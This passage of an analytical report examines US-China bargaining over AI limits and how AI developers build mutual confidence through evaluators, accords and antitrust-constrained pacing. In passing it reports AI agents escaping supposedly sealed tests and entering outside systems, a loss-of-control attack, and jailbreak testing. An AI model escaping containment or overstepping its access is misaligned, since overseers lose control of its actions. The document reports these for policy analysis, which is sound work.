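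Supporters have modest expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a notification system would not require the two governments to trust each other first. He recommends named contacts, agreed types of incident and emergency procedures.

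The governments could test their notification procedures without revealing anything about their best models. They could send a notice about an invented hospital incident at an unannounced hour and record how long it took to reach someone who could act on it. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, though they rarely had anything urgent to send. If nobody answered the test notice, the governments could fix the problem before a real incident.

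## What could states trade for restraint on AI?

The United States and China each control things the other needs, and in 2025 and 2026 they bargained over tariffs, minerals and technology controls. There is no public record of either government offering concessions on any of these in return for limits on AI development. The proposals for such a bargain come from researchers.

### What each side has to offer

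The strongest American asset is computing power. Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones. Chinese companies rent time on these chips in foreign data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. China's strongest asset is its minerals, especially rare earths, which are metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets.

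| What a government could offer | What governments have linked it to | What analysts suggest linking it to |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud access (mainly US) | A share of sales revenue; limits on quantity and users | Verified limits on AI training |
| Rare earths and other minerals (mainly China) | Lower tariffs and the suspension of a US export rule | A halt to new US export controls |
| Tariff cuts and market access (both) | Soybean purchases; action on ingredients for fentanyl | Proof that a country meets AI standards |
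| Access to advanced models (both) | Security rules, in a US scheme that never operated | Joining an agreement on AI limits |
| Safety research (both) | Similar information from the other side | The same |
| Restraint in developing AI (both) | Nothing on record | The other side's restraint, chips or other benefits |

Governments can trade access to AI models only if they control it, and the United States and China have both begun to do so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, though it later lifted the restriction. In October China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, which could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports both steps. The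 Chinese draft does not cover customers who use a model over the internet without receiving a copy, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Access to models may be a weak bargaining chip because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of systematically copying American models this way. Beijing calls the accusations groundless and has threatened to retaliate if Washington targets Chinese AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. If the accusations are true, Chinese firms already get part of what Washington could offer. Washington might want Beijing to promise to stop the copying, but Beijing can hardly offer that while denying that the copying happens.

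Safety research is also hard to trade because scientists publish much of it. Unpublished test results would be worth more. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release in the past year.

### The bargaining of 2025 and 2026

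Washington initially granted export permission in return for money. In August 2025, it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling lower-end AI chips to China if they gave the US government 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025).

That October, Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in a trade war that had at one point pushed tariffs above 100 per cent. China would resume buying American soybeans and suspend its restrictions on rare earth exports. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from about 57 to 47 per cent, a cut Trump justified by citing China's efforts against fentanyl ingredients, according to AsiaOne's *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset*.

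Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* reports that Washington also suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and that China promised general export licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals. The two governments thus traded a technology control for access to minerals, but neither limited its own AI development. The Japan Times' *Trump-Xi truce buys time as both seek leverage in broader fight* (2025) suggested that China's rare earths might limit new American export controls.

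In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider licences for such chips case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters had to certify that the computing power they shipped to China in a given product would not exceed half of what they shipped to American customers. Buyers also had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. The conditions cover quantities, users and military uses, but not the size of the models that buyers train.

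By mid-May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips, but The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks* reported that none had been delivered. Many Chinese AI services were so short of computing power that they had to ration access, yet Chinese officials worried about depending on American chips. So an offer of chips may be worth much less to Beijing than to the companies that want to buy them.

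In September 2026 the United States and China extended their trade truce from November to 10 January 2027. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called such extensions "compliance periods". Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said American officials were anxious about supplies of rare earth magnets and wanted to keep the deal on "a short leash", according to Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*. The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026) reports that the most advanced American chips were not part of the talks.

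On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its controls. A data centre anywhere in the world would need a licence to provide companies based in China with more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips supply, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters would also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies.

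The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and a departure from what the two countries had agreed. NDTV reports that the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. If China's minerals limited American controls, they evidently did not limit them much, though they may have discouraged Washington from going further.

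### Has either government tied AI safety talks to chips?

There is no public record of the United States and China linking restraint on AI to chip controls or trade agreements. Greer said in September 2026 that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026). He had said earlier that the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the Beijing summit in May. China listed the AI dialogue beside trade agreements after the September summit, but Mint reports no condition connecting them.

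At the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) also quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saying that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". But six months after those talks, the two presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons without any announced concession on chips.

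US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Chip controls help protect that lead, so officials who share Bessent's view might see looser controls as a threat to the talks rather than a concession worth making for them.

The governments could have a private understanding, as Nixon and Sato did over textiles, but the events of November 2026 are evidence against one. Washington tightened its chip controls, and three days later the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting still included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

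### Proposals to link AI limits with other benefits

The best-known precedent for exchanging technology for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries renounce nuclear weapons in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI version would give chips, cloud access or the use of advanced models to countries that accept verified limits.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes such benefits in a much stricter plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitored those above 10²². Countries that joined could receive security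 benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United States and China would mainly receive each other's restraint, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead.

Their plan also uses participation linkage. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If that failed, members would disrupt dangerous projects directly. Scher and colleagues want this pressure because they think a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

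Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a less drastic scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met agreed standards. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export AI chips to them. Like the trade rules in the Montreal Protocol, these restrictions would penalise countries for staying outside. Certification would apply to governments instead of individual companies, so all of a country's exporters could lose their markets if its regulator were careless.

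The United States has tried something similar for its own purposes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which offered advanced chips and models to destinations that accepted safety and security measures, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Under the replacement rule, countries that tolerate evasion of American chip controls could face import restrictions. Both rules were meant to keep technology away from rivals and criminals, and neither required the United States to limit its own AI.

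A participation link is unlikely to bring in the United States or China if the other stays out. Each has a large market and its own AI companies, and could supply countries that the other had excluded. If both belonged, an excluded country would have few good alternatives. The two governments would therefore have to strike a bargain with each other before they could put much pressure on anyone else.

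Enforcement linkage would stop the supply of chips after a breach. Cloud access suits this better than chip sales, because a provider can close an account within minutes, while a buyer keeps the chips it already has. A government can threaten to withdraw cloud access only if its rival has it, but Washington's rule of November 2026 restricts such access in order to deny Chinese companies computing power.

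### Would an exchange of chips for limits work?

Suppose the United States agrees to deliver 120,000 chips over a year, and China agrees to keep its training runs below a certain size. China can abandon its restraint at any time, and the United States cannot recall chips it has delivered. But China cannot recover the months of development it has given up, so which government takes the larger risk depends on the delivery schedule.

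| When the chips arrive | How long inspectors take to find a breach | Chips the US could lose if China cheats from the first day | Restraint China could give for nothing if the US never delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | Any length of time | 120,000 | None |
| All at the end | Less than 12 months | None | 12 months |
| 10,000 at the end of each month | 1 month | None | 1 month |
| 10,000 at the end of each month | 4 months | 30,000 | 1 month |

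Monthly deliveries, like a small first step, leave both sides with much less to lose early on if their trust is misplaced. They help less later, because by then China has more chips and fewer deliveries left to lose.

Suppose each monthly batch is worth 1 to China and breaking the limits is worth 4. If inspectors find a breach within a month, China gains more by cheating than by complying when only three batches remain, so it keeps its promise for nine months and ends up with 90,000 chips. If inspectors take four months, China can collect three more batches after it starts cheating, so it gains by breaking the limits after six months. It still ends up with 90,000 chips, but the United States gets three fewer months of restraint. Washington might foresee this and refuse to send the later batches, which would give China a reason to cheat even sooner.

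A continuing supply with no agreed last delivery would reduce this problem. Chips could work this way, since each new generation would give the United States something better to withhold. In November 2025 Bessent suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips once they were a few generations behind its best, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. He did not ask for limits on AI in return, but the United States could make a series of delayed sales conditional on them. The threat to stop selling would weaken as China's own chips improved.

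North Korea's 1994 nuclear deal with the United States was designed to reward it in stages. North Korea froze its plutonium programme and received fuel oil every year. It was also promised two power reactors, but would get their key nuclear parts only after satisfying international inspectors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea never received the reactors. The schedule prevented the largest reward from being handed over too early, but inspectors watching the frozen site could not see what was happening elsewhere.

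Inspectors of an AI agreement would also have to work quickly. An H200 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 10,000 chips would reach the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10²⁴ operations, in about three days. Monthly inspections could therefore miss a breach until after it was complete. Sixteen chips, the most their plan allows outside monitored sites, would need about five years to reach the limit.

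According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. To check what the chips are doing, they could compare a data centre's records with the computing time available and rerun some of the declared work. Another method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not be combined efficiently for a large training run.

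Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart studied needed years of development. They thought one kind of secure processor, which would monitor an AI chip's activity, might take less than two years to design and test before engineers added it to existing chips. The United States could build such controls into the chips it sold, but China would worry about spying or remote shutdown. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in an earlier chip for the Chinese market.

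Monitoring only the imported chips would not be enough, since China could do the forbidden training on chips it made itself. Inspectors would need access to those chips too, and Beijing would probably demand the same access to American data centres. It would also be unlikely to accept limits that held its companies back while American companies carried on. Offering chips is therefore a poor substitute for American restraint, though it might help persuade China to join an agreement that restrained both countries.

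### The main objections

American critics of chip sales to China say the sales would help it catch up in AI and strengthen its armed forces. If the agreement then failed, China would still have the extra computing power. Canada had a similar experience with a research reactor it supplied to India for peaceful use. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

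Supporters of limited sales reply that the chips are not the most advanced and that the United States can cap the number. Sales might also keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Beijing advised against buying Nvidia's H20, which Bessent took as a sign that it feared Nvidia's chips would become the standard in China. Beijing has good reason to avoid such dependence, since it would make any American threat to stop supplies more powerful.

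Chinese companies may also have obtained better chips already. Singh cites research by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who claims that DeepSeek and several other companies developed their latest models on banned Blackwell chips. If DePue is right, legal sales would add less to China's capability than critics fear, but Washington would gain less leverage by offering them.

Another objection is that linking AI safety to trade would put safety at risk in every trade dispute. The article in The Korea Times argues that governments should keep talks on existential risks apart from their economic contest. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University likewise says the talks are not suited to an AI "grand bargain", and recommends separate tracks based on reciprocity, according to 凤凰网's *美方在中美经贸磋商提出AI安全通报机制 中方学者称技术可行但需对等原则* (2026). For example, if limits on AI had depended on the truce, they would have come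 up for renewal in November 2026 and again two months later.

States may not agree to some forms of restraint without getting something in return. China would give up little by joining an AI incident channel, but it has much less reason to accept limits on its best companies while American chip controls remain. The Chinese and American governments could keep the channel separate and bargain only over the limits, though a government angry about a failed bargain might still stop using the channel.

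Beijing would also have to consider whether Trump could deliver the chips. He said in November 2026 that some of his officials wanted to be friendly with China and others wanted "a blowup". William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected a more confrontational period after the new Congress took office in January, with Democrats pressing for strict chip controls. With monthly deliveries, China would lose little if American policy changed, but it might hesitate to make long-term plans around chips that could stop arriving.

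## Can AI developers build confidence in one another?

Competing AI companies have some advantages over rival states because courts and regulators can hold them to their promises. But a promise to slow down together, which would matter most in a race, may be illegal. By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside evaluators see some of their safety work, but the leading developers had not announced a common limit on how fast they build more capable models.

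### How companies differ from states

Usually no court can hold a government to an arms agreement, but customers, investors and prosecutors can all sue a company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Courts can also make a published promise more believable. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam explains in *United States*. Under California's law, a developer must follow the framework it publishes or face fines, but it may still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

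People also move between AI companies far more easily than officers move between armies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Employees who leave know what the company did in private, which makes cheating harder to hide. But they can also spread trade secrets, which gives companies a reason to restrict what their staff know.

The largest developers compete for consumers, programmers, businesses and governments at once. This multimarket contact could help them enforce agreements with each other, but competition law forbids many of the agreements that firms would want to enforce this way.

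*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. Each matches a part of the assurance game: high trust that others will cooperate (p), a large shared gain if they do (R), a small loss from being exploited (S), a small gain from exploiting others (T) and a large shared loss if everyone cuts corners (P). A cautious company whose rival races ahead normally loses customers, not territory as a state might, so it should fear being exploited (S) less than a state does. But developers who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance will see that loss as closer to conquest.

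### Would a company that meant to race take the same steps?

Kydd's reasoning about costly signals implies that a safety measure is evidence of restraint only if a company that meant to race would lose more by adopting it than a cautious company would.

| Step | What the company gives up | Would it put off a company that meant to race? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing system cards | Staff time and some flattering secrecy | Hardly, if the company chooses the tests |
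| Reporting incidents | Reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit | Somewhat, if racing causes more accidents |
| Letting a rival test models already on sale | Control over some bad publicity | Hardly |
| Sharing warnings about threats | Very little | Hardly, since it gets warnings in return |
| Admitting evaluators who can publish freely | Secrecy about broken promises | Yes, if it has made promises that limit racing |
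| Pausing training | Time | Yes |

Incident reports are a better signal of a company's safety when the law requires them. A company that cuts corners should have more accidents to report, so the requirement hurts it more. When reporting is voluntary, a careless company can stay silent and look safer than an honest one. Anthropic took that risk in 2026 when it disclosed that Claude models had left supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems. Tom's Guide describes the incident in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

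In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at deciding which instructions took priority but worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

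Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests, and each let a competitor criticise its products in public. But the models were already on the market, and the tests did not include OpenAI's next one, GPT-5. The exchange was a friendly gesture that revealed little about future plans, like the visits the presidents of Argentina and Brazil made to each other's nuclear plants.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models under an agreement they signed in 2025. A company that meant to race its rivals would also want to know about a new method of attack, so taking part is weak evidence of its intentions. The warnings can still prevent harm, as a hotline can.

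A pause is more convincing, because a company that meant to race would not want to lose the time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. But OpenAI also had to regain control of its agents, so even a reckless company might have paused in its position.

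### The evaluator pledge as a test of GRIT

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, and finally that all governments do so. Without waiting for anyone else, Anthropic pledged to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match the pledge.

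So far this followed Osgood's GRIT closely. Anthropic announced a unilateral step before taking it, explained its purpose and invited a response. The step was also fairly safe, since Anthropic could end the access if it regretted granting it.

Anthropic began carrying out the pledge a month later. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

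| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Pledged as ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | What each agreed project needs |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages; limits on which staff evaluators can talk to |
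| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

The details about METR's access come from *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. That makes Anthropic's step reasonably checkable, although its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, still needs approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

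OpenAI responded, but not in kind. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired accused it of retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

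thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of the pledge. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower project than the one it had proposed. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as an essential part of the deal.

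Osgood would probably have advised Anthropic to continue METR's access and wait for a better response before taking a larger risk. OpenAI's response may not be final, since Transluce expects a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

### What evaluators can and cannot prove

An evaluator can reassure rivals only about promises the company has made. Anthropic had called for slower development but had not promised to slow down alone. In November a separate METR study, which had begun before the pledge, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI's help with the research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

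This does not show that Amodei's call was insincere, because in an assurance game, a developer that wants everyone to slow down will still race if it expects the others to race. But a developer that never meant to slow down would also race, so rivals learn little about which kind of developer Anthropic is.

The study also exposed a conflict between reassurance and secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give rivals a roadmap.

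Rivals therefore have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Gyges argues that they should not trust METR's, because it has too few staff, has social ties to people at AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though companies give it free use of their models. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has closer commercial ties because it is paid for the work and already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

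METR reported that Anthropic was speeding up just as its chief executive urged the industry to slow down. This is some evidence of METR's independence, since an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have been less likely to report such an unflattering finding.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

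More than two months later, most of the accord had yet to be carried out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that officials and the companies set on 3 December. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. It would also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same January date. OpenAI presents its evaluator pilots as part of its commitments under the accord.

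Signing the accord was a weak signal of restraint, since companies choose their own auditors and none has to slow down. The accord's advantage over Anthropic's pledge is that all six companies accepted similar duties together, so none has to fear bearing the expense alone. Because of the deadlines, everyone can also start with a simple check of whether each company has an auditor by the new year.

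### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In February 2026, seven months before it made the evaluator pledge, Anthropic removed an important commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had revised earlier commitments too. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model without first defining the next level of safeguards as fully as its 2023 policy had promised.

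A reasonable argument for the February change is that if one company pauses and its rivals continue, less careful developers may take the lead. But a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead applies when pausing would set the developer back least. If three developers are within two months of each other and each would pause only with a six-month lead, none would pause, however dangerous their models became.

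In April 2025, OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Such a clause can support reciprocity, because a company gains less by cutting its safeguards if it expects rivals to cut theirs in return. But the clause can also start a downward spiral, especially when companies keep some of their safeguards secret. Suppose two companies each begin with safeguards worth 100 and match whatever they see, but each can see only 90 per cent of what the other has. The first drops to 90. The second then sees only 81 and drops to 81. The sixth cut leaves one company with safeguards worth about 53, although neither meant to be the first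 to weaken them. If each had ignored apparent gaps of up to 10 per cent, neither would have made any cuts. Evaluators who could see the hidden safeguards would also help prevent these mistaken cuts.

A promise to pause if others verifiably pause would avoid the spiral, because a mistake would delay the pause without weakening anyone's existing safeguards. There seems to be some interest in such a promise. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* cites a July 2026 statement in which senior staff from several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

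### What could companies withdraw from each other?

AI developers depend on each other despite being rivals. Google, for instance, sells computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In principle, it could reserve the right to stop selling to a customer that broke its own safety commitments. No supplier is publicly known to have done this with a rival developer. If Google stopped selling, it would lose revenue, and the customer might suspect that Google was using safety as an excuse to harm a competitor.

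In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, accusing it of violating the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. In effect, Anthropic made commercial access depend on good conduct but kept safety work separate. This fits the argument that companies should not punish one another by withholding what everyone needs in an emergency. Withholding a warning about a dangerous flaw, for example, would punish a company that broke an agreement, but it would also endanger that company's customers and anyone its models might attack.

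### The limits set by competition law

Developers can share warnings about threats with little legal risk, but an agreement on the pace of development is much riskier. Holland & Knight explains that American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements simply to restrict output. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Nobody knows which test a court would apply to a joint slowdown. A deal to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend.

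Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds a useful precedent in a 2014 cybersecurity statement, in which the government advised that companies could usually exchange technical information about threats, as opposed to prices, output or strategic plans. AI incident reports and model weaknesses fit the first category fairly well, but release dates and training budgets do not.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. The subscribers argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies'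 public statements.

The lawsuit shows how competition law can conflict with GRIT's public invitations to reciprocate. When a company invites competitors to slow down and they publicly agree, a court might see the agreement as a conspiracy. The evaluator pledge was safer because each company could admit evaluators without coordinating with anyone.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Industry requests may have gone further. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson worried that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the largest companies from competition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar concerns among lawmakers and smaller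 technology companies. The Justice Department offered to meet any developer with a specific problem. It can also review a proposed collaboration in advance, but its approval would not stop private lawsuits.

A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would remove the need for a private agreement. The Decoder reported that Amodei had already called in June 2026 for mandatory testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models.

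### Can more openness make a race worse?

Confidence-building between developers could backfire if it reveals how close the race is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster is. They find that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other, or when they know more about each other's capabilities.

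A version with two teams shows why. Let d be the leader's advantage in capability, s the leader's level of precautions and also the probability that its win is safe, and e, from 0 to 1, how much each team minds the other winning. A team values a safe win at 1 and a safe win by its rival at 1 − e. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. If it instead cuts its own precautions to just below s − d, it wins, with an expected payoff of about s − d. The follower accepts defeat only if s is no greater than d/e, so the leader cannot take more precautions than that without giving the follower a reason to cut its own.

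| Leader's advantage (d) | Hostility (e) | Most precautions the leader can take | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the model, a leader that discovers its advantage is 0.1 instead of 0.4 has to cut its precautions sharply, and reducing hostility from 0.8 to 0.2 restores them. The model leaves out courts, regulators and any chance to cooperate over time, so its results are not forecasts. But it gives developers a reason to share evidence about their safeguards more freely than evidence about their speed. METR's report on Anthropic revealed more about speed than about safeguards, and could have made a nervous rival hurry.

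*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) is more encouraging about promises. In its model, successful strategies spread among developers, and voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes when other developers or an institution punish those who break them. The only penalty for breaking the evaluator pledges is bad publicity.

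There is little evidence about how people behave in AI races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which participants represented companies and governments. The people who ran the games had the impression that racing repeatedly made the games less stable and that players found it hard to reconcile corporate and national interests. They did not test these impressions in a controlled experiment.

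Developers outside an agreement limit how long its members can slow down without losing their lead. If the members are six months ahead of an outsider and slow to half speed while the outsider continues as before, their lead would disappear in a year. Several Chinese developers are close enough for this to matter, and none of them signed the White House accord. Amodei's plan is meant to preserve the American lead while companies slow down, but private companies would need their governments to control chip exports and inspect data centres in China.
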